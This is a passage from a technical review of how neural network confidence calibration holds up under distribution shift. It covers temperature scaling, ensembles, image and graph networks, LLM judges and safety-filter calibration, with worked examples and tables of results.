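Shao and colleagues chose their target because a network can still classify many out-of-distribution inputs correctly. The same fact limits every method that lowers confidence as inputs become less familiar. Let $a(c, s)$ be the accuracy of predictions with original confidence $c$ and OOD score $s$, where a higher score means a less familiar input. Raising the temperature with $s$ is right only if $a(c, s)$ falls as $s$ rises at fixed $c$. A network can make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs without needing this correction, because its original confidence may already have fallen by the right amount.

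The condition fails when an input is unusual but easy to classify. Suppose a network trained on city streets distinguishes cars from trucks. Images of streets in thick fog and images of single vehicles in an empty desert are equally far from its training data. The network's confidence is 0.95 on all of them, but the desert images are easy to classify because nothing hides the vehicle.

| Images | Accuracy | Temperature needed | Confidence at a shared temperature of 1.62 |
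|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy street | 75% | 2.68 | 0.86 |
| Vehicle in a desert | 97% | 0.85 | 0.86 |

A temperature based on distance must treat the fog and desert images alike. If they are equally common, the best shared temperature is 1.62, which leaves the confidence 0.11 too high in fog and 0.11 too low in the desert. ECE would be zero because the two errors cancel. If the network received only desert images, any temperature above 1 would make its calibration worse.

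The opposite failure occurs when an input looks familiar but is likely to be misclassified. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) points out that density-aware calibration ignores the labels of the neighbours. An image whose neighbours are all cats and one whose neighbours are half cats and half dogs can have the same distances to their neighbours. *CORE* (2026), a paper on OOD detection, notes that scores computed from logits, such as energy, miss any unfamiliar input that produces confident logits. Energy-based scaling would therefore give a wolf the same temperature as a typical dog if the two had the same logits.

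ProCal, an earlier method, tries to remove the extra overconfidence that networks show far from their training data, so that confidence is equally reliable in sparse and dense regions. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) objects that this doesn't guarantee better calibration.

One possible improvement is to measure the distance to correct predictions instead of to all training data. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, do this for detectors that locate vehicles and pedestrians in three dimensions. They model the density of the detector's internal features for training objects that it found correctly. If $d$ is the log-density for a new detection, standardized on the calibration set, the temperature is

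$$T(x) = T_0\,\bigl(1 + \gamma \tanh(s_T\, d)\bigr)$$

where the fit determines the sensitivity $s_T$. The factor in brackets stays between $1-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, so a single strange density can't make the temperature extreme. With $T_0 = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, the temperature stays between 0.75 and 2.25. Beemelmanns and colleagues report better calibration than standard post-hoc methods on both familiar and shifted data, for a camera-based and a laser-based detector. The combined score of Shin and Kim also uses correct predictions as its reference, but it would need a further fit before anyone could read it as a probability of being right.

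*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) adapts the temperature without an OOD score, based on how an input's confidence ranks among those of other inputs. A distribution shift that shrinks or stretches all the logits roughly preserves these ranks, but the method depends on the shift not reordering the inputs much.

A score also needs to show what kind of unfamiliarity is present, since a noisy picture of a dog calls for somewhat lower confidence and a picture of an unknown animal for as little as possible. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, tried to separate the two. If $\phi$ is the feature vector, $v_k$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the angle between them, the gap between the largest and the average logit (without additive biases) is

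$$\max_k z_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k = \|\phi\|\,\Bigl(\max_k \|v_k\|\cos\alpha_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|v_k\|\cos\alpha_k\Bigr)$$

They use the length $\|\phi\|$ to detect covariate shift, because they expect images with an unusual style to produce weaker activations. They use the factor in brackets to detect new classes, because the features of an unknown object should point less clearly towards any one class. This factor would still miss an unknown object such as a wolf if its features pointed straight at "dog".

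## How the three families hold up when the data shift

A correction fitted after training is right only for data on which the network is as overconfident as it was on the calibration set. Take the two-class network whose logit gap is always 4. It was right 88% of the time on the calibration set, so its temperature was 2.01 and its corrected confidence 0.88. Suppose new conditions lower its accuracy to 70% and leave the logits as they were. The corrected confidence is now 0.18 too high, and the right temperature would be

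$$T = \frac{4}{\ln(0.70/0.30)} \approx 4.7$$

The old temperature is still better than no correction, because the uncorrected confidence of 0.982 is 0.28 too high. But the log loss after the correction is 0.73, worse than the 0.69 of a fifty-fifty guess. Using a temperature of 4.7 from the start would have made the confidence on familiar inputs 0.18 too low.

In practice the logits change too. If the gap had shrunk from 4 to 1.7, the old temperature would have given a confidence of 0.70, which would have matched the accuracy. A fixed correction therefore fails to the extent that accuracy falls further than confidence, which it usually does. Ovadia and colleagues published the first large study of this problem in 2019. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that post-hoc calibration fell short under shift,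 while ensembles stayed calibrated.

This section covers shifts that change the conditions, the subtypes or the mix of cases but add no new classes, so every input still has a valid label.

### Eight tasks with realistic shifts

Most later studies used artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. Roschewitz and colleagues instead collected eight image tasks in which the shift comes from a real difference between data sources.

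| Task | Classes | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 (animals) | 17 | some subtypes of each class | other subtypes |
| Entity30 (animals and objects) | 30 | some subtypes of each class | other subtypes |
| Tissue slides | 2 | three hospitals | two other hospitals |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | one collection | another collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | one collection | two other collections |
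| Breast density | 4 | one mammography scanner | five other scanners, and another image type |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | some locations | other locations |
| DomainNet (objects) | 345 | photographs | clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings, sketches |

In four of the tasks (chest X-rays, eye disease, wildlife cameras and DomainNet), class frequencies also change, so these are not pure covariate shifts. The study covers 420 networks. Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four pretrained models (five for the medical tasks), with each of five losses: cross-entropy, label smoothing, an entropy penalty, focal loss, and label smoothing together with the entropy penalty. They then compared ten post-hoc methods, measuring ECE and the Brier score.

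For single networks, adding unrelated texture photographs to the calibration set helped most. It improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, whatever the training loss, even for medical scans that look nothing like the photographs. Plain temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as energy-based scaling, which Kim and Kwon designed for shifted data. The difference between methods with and without the extra images was statistically significant, but there was no significant difference between the methods once all of them used the images, so the energy score itself seems to add little.

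The extra images raise the fitted temperature, so using them assumes that the network will become more overconfident. They made calibration on familiar data worse in five tasks: Living17, Entity30, tissue slides, chest X-rays and eye disease. One texture image for every ten calibration images was a reasonable compromise, though the best ratio differed between tasks.

Density-aware calibration, which raises the temperature for inputs far from the training data, helped substantially on mammograms, made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays, and worsened calibration on tissue slides when combined with some of the other corrections. Tomani and colleagues had found an improvement in 59 of 60 cases, but they averaged over clean and artificially corrupted images. Each added step of noise or blur moves an image further from the training data, but when the hospital or stain changes,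 that distance does not necessarily rise with the error rate.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a training method with a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it is too early to know whether this advantage carries over to natural shifts. Better calibration on familiar images also does not guarantee better calibration on corrupted ones. For example, the slow final layer of *Calibration in One Go* had a worse Brier score than ordinary training on corrupted CIFAR-10.

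Among the training losses, label smoothing combined with the entropy penalty did best without post-hoc calibration. On shifted data it had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30 its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method was as consistent alone. Roschewitz and colleagues fixed the strengths in advance (0.05 for the smoothing and 0.1 for the penalty), so they did not tune them on the shifted data. Balanced accuracy was about the same for all the losses.

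After a post-hoc correction, the losses no longer differed consistently, so the study gives little reason to change the training loss if a correction will follow. For someone who can't fit a correction, the combined loss is a good substitute, because on shifted data its uncorrected outputs were not significantly different from those of post-hoc methods that used unrelated images.

Pretraining made a larger difference than the choice of calibration method. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction followed. Size doesn't explain this, because among networks trained from scratch the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and a vision transformer trained from scratch did worse than a pretrained one of the same size. Corrections were still useful after pretraining. Temperature scaling with unrelated images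 had the best average of familiar and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks. Without a correction, the combined loss was again the best, leading on six tasks, but on three of those it worsened calibration on familiar data.

### Ensembles, and why extra caution hurts them

Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of three networks chosen at random from those they had trained. Whichever correction they tested, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members. Fitting a temperature for each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data, while fitting one temperature to the average gave a lower ECE on familiar data in five tasks.

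A small calculation shows where this trade-off comes from. Suppose three two-class networks each have a corrected confidence of 0.88 and are right 88% of the time, with independent errors. If all three agree, their average confidence is 0.88. If one disagrees, it is (0.88 + 0.88 + 0.12)/3 = 0.63. The ensemble is therefore right more often than any member, but its confidence is lower. Now suppose each member's accuracy falls to 70% while its confidence stays at 0.88.

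| | Familiar data: accuracy | Familiar data: confidence | Shifted data: accuracy | Shifted data: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Average of three corrected networks | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| The same average, corrected again | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The third row assumes a perfect correction on familiar data, which gives unanimous predictions a confidence of 0.997 and split ones 0.88. The second row is underconfident on familiar data, and this margin limits overconfidence when accuracy falls. Its confidence also falls under shift, because the members disagree more often (63% of the time, up from 32%). Correcting the average a second time removes the margin. Real networks share many of their errors, so all these effects are smaller in practice.

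Ensembles should not use the unrelated images, because adding them to the calibration set made ensembles worse on shifted eye, breast and tissue images, and worse still on familiar data. The margin suggests that this happens because averaging has already lowered the confidence, and a higher temperature lowers it too far. The best results in the study came from ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models, each corrected by ordinary temperature scaling before averaging.

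Calibrating an ensemble's members before averaging them can also improve accuracy. Suppose network A gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and network B gives it 0.20. Their average is 0.595, so the ensemble predicts class 1. If A is badly overconfident and its probability should be only 0.70, the average is 0.45 and the ensemble predicts class 2. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) combined a standard network with one trained to be robust to shift. Each network was first given a temperature that made its average confidence match its accuracy on familiar data. The averages over 11 natural shifts were as follows.

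| Model | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Both, corrected and averaged | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble's members were usually still very miscalibrated on the shifted data, so the gain in accuracy doesn't require them to stay calibrated. The gain depends more on the kind of shift. The ensemble does well if a cue that the standard network relies on merely disappears, but if the cue starts to point to the wrong class, the ensemble's accuracy is between those of its members.

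### Networks that start out underconfident

The argument so far depends on the network being overconfident to begin with, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that some newer image networks are underconfident. They compared three networks from 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs (a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer). On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate, but their underconfidence made them worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the vision transformer. Minderer and colleagues had reported in 2021 that accuracy and calibration were improving together.

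Underconfidence is easy to correct when the test data resemble the training data. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the vision transformer's to 0.021. Isotonic regression and splines did even better.

The pattern reversed under shift. Hekler and colleagues tested 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths, as well as two natural test sets, ImageNet-V2 (newer images collected by the original procedure) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them). As the corruption grew stronger, the uncorrected ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, it rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

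Temperature scaling could make calibration worse when the data shifted. For EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no correction. Every other post-hoc method tested also made EVA's calibration worse at those levels. EVA's calibration worsened even on ImageNet-V2, a fairly mild shift. For ConvNeXt, the corrections greatly improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

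Shift makes networks more confident relative to their accuracy, so an underconfident network can undergo some shift before it becomes overconfident. Suppose a two-class network has a constant logit gap of 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88, and an accuracy of 95% on familiar data. The best temperature is $2/\ln 19 = 0.68$, which raises the confidence to 0.95.

| Accuracy on new data | Error of the raw confidence | Error after the correction |
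|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| 0.85 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Correcting an underconfident network removes the margin by which its accuracy exceeds its confidence. If $c$ is the raw confidence, $a$ the accuracy on familiar data and the logits don't change, the correction makes calibration worse as soon as accuracy falls below $(c+a)/2$, here 91.5%. Under the same conditions, correcting an overconfident network helps however far accuracy falls.

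After correction, the newer networks had lower ECE than the older ones even under severe shift, so Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with a simple correction. This is sound advice for mild shifts, but the ImageNet-A result is a reason to skip the correction if severe shifts are likely and some underconfidence on ordinary inputs is tolerable.

With one network per design, the study can't determine what caused the underconfidence, because the newer networks differ from the older ones in architecture, pretraining, data augmentation and regularization. One experiment suggests that architecture wasn't the cause. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, ECE rose with the error rate, as it did for the older networks. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on vast numbers of images similar to the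 test images.

### Where the two studies agree

Roschewitz and colleagues found post-hoc correction worthwhile under shift even for pretrained networks, while Hekler and colleagues found that it can backfire. This apparent conflict probably arises because the networks were initially miscalibrated in different directions. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on specialized tasks, where everything that lowered confidence (unrelated images, softer training targets, averaging) helped on shifted data, as one would expect if the networks were overconfident. The skin-lesion experiment, the closest match to their setting, also showed the usual pattern.

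On this reading, the fitted temperature is a useful warning. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and will probably still help after a shift, though not enough. If the temperature is below 1, the correction raises confidence and removes underconfidence that might have been useful after the shift. Adding unrelated images would raise such a temperature towards 1 and preserve some of that underconfidence, but Hekler and colleagues didn't test this.

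Both studies also suggest that corrections with more parameters lose their advantage under shift. On the most strongly corrupted images, temperature scaling gave the vision transformer a lower ECE than isotonic regression or splines, which had done better on clean images. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) trained a 50-layer ResNet on some subtypes of each class, fitted corrections on those subtypes and tested on others. Vector scaling improved calibration most on the subtypes it was fitted to but transferred worst to new ones. On a set of 17 animal classes, its ECE on new subtypes was 0.253, against 0.196 for temperature scaling.

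Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on the new subtypes of every dataset in that study, but the remaining error was large. On one dataset it lowered ECE from 0.217 to 0.178, and on another from 0.193 to 0.083, which was still six times the error on familiar subtypes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, a temperature fitted on clear images did not improve one model's ECE of 0.40 under heavy cloud. Ensembles helped partly. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

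### Language models that grade answers

A language model often serves as a judge, estimating the probability that another model's answer is correct. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction to these probabilities fitted on one kind of task works on another. Their main experiment used eight small open models as judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming, summarization and reading comprehension. Testing each judge on every ordered pair of different tasks gave 448 transfers. They fitted most corrections on 24 labelled answers from the first task and tested them on 24 from the second.

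| Correction | Where the labels came from | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | one other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
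| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

The average uncorrected Brier score was 0.414, so these gains are large. Platt scaling has one more parameter than temperature scaling, and the extra parameter transfers badly. It lets the correction move every probability towards the accuracy on the first task, which temperature scaling can't do because it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope fell almost to zero, so the "corrected" probability was nearly the same for every answer.

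Calibrating on 16 labels from the new task worked better than calibrating on 24 from an old one. The advantage is small and uncertain with temperature scaling, because the intervals for 9% and 13% overlap almost completely, but much larger with Platt scaling. Even in the best case the ECE was about 0.25, so these judges' numbers are not reliable as probabilities even after correction.

Platt scaling fitted on another task's labels hurt the stronger judge more, which fits the pattern in Hekler and colleagues' image networks. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an uncorrected Brier score of 0.299. Fitting on another task worsened the score by 0.018 on average, and made it worse in 55% of transfers, while fitting on the new task improved it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger commercial model from 2025, started at 0.232. Fitting on another task worsened its score by 0.052, and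 fitting on the new task improved it by 0.052. The Claude result comes from one model and 56 transfers, so it only suggests a trend.

Afrin and Shihab show that the difference in accuracy between the two tasks can't, in general, predict failure. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.25 to half of the answers and 0.75 to the other half. If those answers are right 25% and 75% of the time, the judge is calibrated and accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 50%. If a new task reverses the two frequencies, accuracy is still 50%, but every probability is off by 0.5. In the experiments, the accuracy difference had a correlation of 0.25 with the harm from Platt scaling, with an interval that included zero. For answers written by a different model, the correlation was 0.09.

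### What reweighting assumes

If one knows how the inputs have changed, one can reweight the old labelled data to resemble the new data before fitting a correction. Each old case gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{f_{\text{new}}(x)}{f_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

where $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ are the densities of the inputs before and after the shift. For any correction $g$ and loss $\ell$, the average loss on the new data then equals the weighted average on the old:

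$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[\ell(g, Y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[w(X)\,\ell(g, Y)\bigr]$$

In the earlier example, half of the predictions at 0.9 are for easy cases and are always right, and half are for hard cases and are right 80% of the time. If three quarters of the new cases are hard, easy cases get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and hard ones a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The weighted accuracy, which requires no new labels, is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.85, the true accuracy on the new mix.

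Reweighting the old data to match the new relies on two assumptions. The relation between input and label must stay the same, so if the classifier was right on 80% of hard cases before the shift, it must still be right on 80% of them afterwards. Every kind of input in the new data must also occur in the old data, because weighting can't make up for missing cases. If instead the classes become more or less common, the weight for each class is its new frequency divided by its old one. This assumes that the inputs within each class look the same as before.

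Without labels for the new data, no method can guarantee calibration unless it assumes something about the shift. Suppose all the new answers look alike and get the same score, and nobody knows whether 25% or 75% of them are correct. Any single probability is then wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases, and more unlabelled data wouldn't help.

Afrin and Shihab tested reweighting on artificial shifts built to satisfy or break these assumptions, and then on the real task changes. The figures are Brier scores for Platt scaling.

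| Shift | No weights | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only, strong | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Inputs only, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Class frequencies only | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Relation between score and label | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | – |

Importance weighting works when its assumptions hold and the shift is strong enough to matter. On the real tasks it changed nothing, because the old and new questions hardly overlapped. The weights are usually estimated by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and here that classifier nearly always succeeded. A case it confidently recognizes as old should get a weight near zero. If that is true of all the old cases, rescaling their weights to average 1 makes them all nearly equal, and the fit is the same as without weights. The classifier used only word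 frequencies, so a representation closer to the judge's own might show more overlap. On the same tasks, correcting for changed class frequencies worsened the Brier score by 0.023 and did harm in 49% of transfers.

### Content filters

Filters that check the prompts and responses of language models face constant shift, since users, topics and the models themselves change. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine such filters, each a language model, on 12 benchmarks. All were poorly calibrated, mostly through overconfidence. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 for prompts and 0.114 for responses. One filter, WildGuard, classified prompts written to evade filters with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE on them was 0.349.

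Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each filter on XSTest, a small benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, and applied it to the other datasets. They describe the result as effective, but their averages for prompts include XSTest itself. Without XSTest, three of the six filters improved and three got worse, none by more than 0.01 in average ECE. For responses, eight of nine filters improved, by 0.005 to 0.033, while MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated, worsened from 0.114 to 0.145.

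Temperature scaling reduces calibration error far more when the temperature is fitted on data that match the test set. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked six general-purpose language models to flag harmful content from seven benchmarks. Temperatures fitted on half of the pooled items lowered ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so the models were extremely overconfident. These models differ from the dedicated filters that Liu and colleagues tested, but the contrast suggests that the mismatch between calibration and test data limited the earlier gains more than temperature scaling itself did.

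The most accurate safety filters do not always have the most reliable confidence on unfamiliar data. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers on unfamiliar benchmarks, but their confidence was less reliable than that of a new filter, LLaDA-Guard, which had an average ECE of 0.0875. LLaDA-Guard compares how well a text fits a model of safe content and a model of unsafe content, instead of predicting the label directly.

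### Graph networks, where the error has a formula

A graph network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives the exact effect of a shift on calibration for a simple version with two equally common classes and normally distributed features. A network calibrated on the original graph assigns confidence $1/(1+e^{-t})$ to a prediction with logit gap $t$, but its accuracy on the new graph is $1/(1+e^{-\kappa t})$, where $\kappa$ depends on the shift. The best temperature for the new graph is therefore $1/\kappa$.

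The number $\kappa$ depends on homophily, the share $h$ of edges that join two nodes of the same class:

$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_{\text{new}}-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_{\text{old}}(1-h_{\text{old}})\rho\bigr)}{(2h_{\text{old}}-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_{\text{new}}(1-h_{\text{new}})\rho\bigr)}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how clearly the features separate the classes. Suppose $\rho = 1$ and 80% of the original edges join nodes of the same class. If this share falls to 65%, $\kappa$ is 0.43, a prediction made with confidence 0.88 is right only 70% of the time, and the best temperature is 2.3. If the share rises to 90%, $\kappa$ is 1.61, a prediction made with the same confidence is right 96% of the time, and the best temperature is 0.62. A shift can therefore cause underconfidence when the new data are easier than the old, but adding noise to the features always causes overconfidence in this model. In simulations, the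 predicted temperatures were off by 0.11 on average.

When the whole graph shifts in the same way, one temperature is enough, and using a separate one for each node can't improve calibration. But that temperature is hard to find without labels. Bahi's method estimates the accuracy on the new graph from the network's confidence and from how often perturbing the input changes its predictions. It then picks the temperature at which average confidence equals the estimated accuracy. The table shows ECE for five real graphs after Bahi added noise to their features.

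| Graph | Same-class edges | Uncorrected | Temperature from the original graph | Temperature from estimated accuracy | Temperature from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 5% | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 38% | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 59% | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 68% | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 84% | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

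The old temperature improved calibration on four of the five real graphs and worsened it on the fifth. On synthetic graphs, the label-free method had roughly halved the error that remained after applying the old temperature, but on all five real graphs its ECE was higher than with no correction. On amazon-ratings it estimated an accuracy of 81% when the actual accuracy was 38%, so it raised the confidence of a network that was already overconfident.

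## What each family costs in accuracy, data and computing, and how they combine

A post-hoc correction takes little computing but needs labelled data that the network has not trained on. A train-time method needs control over training, and tuning each extra setting requires training the network again. OOD-based methods can act at either stage, so they have two columns in the table. $K$ is the number of classes.

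| Cost | Post-hoc map | Train-time loss or penalty | Training with outliers | OOD score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data held back | hundreds to thousands of examples | none to fit, some to tune | none to fit, some to tune | none for a threshold, some for an input-dependent temperature |
| Outlier data | none, or a few unrelated images | none | a large, varied collection, or a generator | none, or up to a few thousand images |
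| Retraining | no | yes | yes, or some extra epochs | no |
| Tuning | none for a temperature, penalties for large maps | at least one strength | strength and choice of outliers | choice of score and threshold |
| Extra parameters | 1 to $K(K+1)$ | usually none | usually none | few, but distance scores store training features |
| Extra work per prediction | negligible | usually none | usually none | negligible for logit scores, a neighbour search for distances |
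| Access needed | outputs | training code and data | training code and data | logits, or inner layers and training data |
| Possible change in accuracy | none for a temperature, gain or loss for larger maps | gain or loss | usually small | none, unless it withholds answers |

*h-calibration* lists lower accuracy among the drawbacks of changing how a classifier is trained, but the effect varies with the method. In 2026, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues measured the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 as 73.9% with cross-entropy, 72.7% with the MMCE penalty, 74.7% with label smoothing and 78.3% with Mixup.

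Post-hoc maps that can change the predicted class carry a similar risk when calibration data are scarce. In *Calibration in One Go*, matrix scaling fitted 110 parameters to 10,000 calibration images on CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose from 90.5% to 90.7%. On CIFAR-100, it fitted 10,100 parameters to 2,500 images, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 46.4%.

### The price of a calibration set

Suppose a project has 50,000 labelled examples and holds back 5,000, leaving 45,000 for training. If test error halves with every tenfold increase in training data, losing a tenth of the data raises the error by about 3% in relative terms, for example from 25% to 25.8%. How quickly error falls with more data varies between tasks, but the loss in accuracy is usually small for a dataset of this size.

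Accuracy can be measured more precisely when more held-back examples fall in the confidence range of interest. For a confidence bin with $n$ examples and accuracy $a$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. The table gives this error for $a = 0.8$.

| Share of the set in the bin | 5,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| One tenth | 0.018 | 0.057 |
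| One hundredth | 0.057 | 0.18 |

With 5,000 examples and a tenth of them in the bin, a 95% interval for the bin's accuracy runs from about 0.765 to 0.835. With 500 examples and the same share in the bin, it runs from 0.69 to 0.91, which is too wide to distinguish a calibrated bin from a badly overconfident one. An accurate network makes most of its predictions with high confidence, so its middle bins can easily hold only a hundredth of the examples.

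Temperature scaling fits one parameter to all the examples, so 500 can be enough, even though most bins would contain too few to estimate their accuracy well. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, varied the size of the calibration set from 1,000 to 5,000 images. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE even with the small sets, while histogram binning needed more data.

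Post-hoc methods often need no extra examples, because most projects already hold back a validation set to choose settings. In 2022, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues kept 10% of their training data for validation and fitted the post-hoc corrections on the same examples. Methods that need no calibration set still tend to use validation data. *Calibration in One Go* held back 20% of the training images on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 5% on CIFAR-100, to select its learning rates and the epoch at which to save the network.

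### Computing time

Fitting a temperature to 5,000 images in 100 classes with 30 bisection steps requires about 15 million exponentials, which an ordinary processor can compute in a fraction of a second. Larger calibration maps differ widely in speed. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that Platt scaling, fitted to one class at a time, was about a hundred times as fast as splines.

Training takes far more computing. For their work on early stopping, Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of network on three image datasets, ten times each, in around 300 GPU-hours, or about five per network. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tried six weights for their MDCA penalty in 2022, and a search like that would take 30 GPU-hours at this rate. Stochastic masking, which retrains only the classifier, adds about 5% to one training run. ACET needs roughly 20 times the computing of ordinary training, because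 it takes 40 gradient steps for each noise image and noise makes up half of every batch.

Most train-time methods add no work at prediction time. The variational form of two-stage training is an exception, because it averages over several random samples. *Calibration in One Go* reports that going from one sample to ten lowered its log loss on CIFAR-10 from 0.39 to 0.34. Each extra sample reruns only the last layers, whereas an ensemble of ten networks takes ten times the computation of a single network. A nearest-neighbour score has to search stored vectors for each prediction, and 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers take up about 100 megabytes per layer.

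### When a training loss hinders a later correction

A training loss and a post-hoc correction act at different stages, so they can be combined. Wang and colleagues found that doing so often gave worse calibration than correcting a network trained with plain cross-entropy. They compared cross-entropy with label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the absolute size of the logits, using a 32-layer ResNet for images and a small convolutional network for text. The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs.

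| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.019 → 0.012 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.029 → 0.027 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.081 → 0.039 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| 20 News (articles) | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.133 → 0.027 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

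Before the correction, cross-entropy was the worst calibrated loss on all four datasets. Afterwards it had the lowest ECE on SVHN and CIFAR-10, practically tied with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, and came second on the news articles. Wang and colleagues had chosen the strength of each softer loss by its ECE on the test data, which favours those losses in the comparison before correction. Focal loss reduced accuracy on the news articles from 73% to 59%.

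Their explanation is that the softer losses bring average confidence into line with average accuracy but compress the differences between easy and hard examples. Suppose half of a two-class network's examples are easy and half are hard, and it gets 99% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right. In this example, cross-entropy training makes all the logit gaps four times too large. A softer loss gives confidences of 0.90 on the easy examples and 0.79 on the hard ones, whose average matches the average accuracy.

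| Training | Confidence, easy / hard | ECE | Best temperature | Corrected confidence, easy / hard | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.14 | 4.0 | 0.99 / 0.70 | 0 |
| Softer loss | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.09 |

A network trained with label smoothing is underconfident on easy cases and overconfident on hard ones. Temperature scaling moves both confidences in the same direction, so the best temperature is close to 1 and has almost no effect. In the experiments, the fitted temperatures were between 0.96 and 1.11 for label smoothing and between 1.82 and 4.18 for cross-entropy. After scaling, the smoothed CIFAR-10 network was still overconfident on its less certain predictions.

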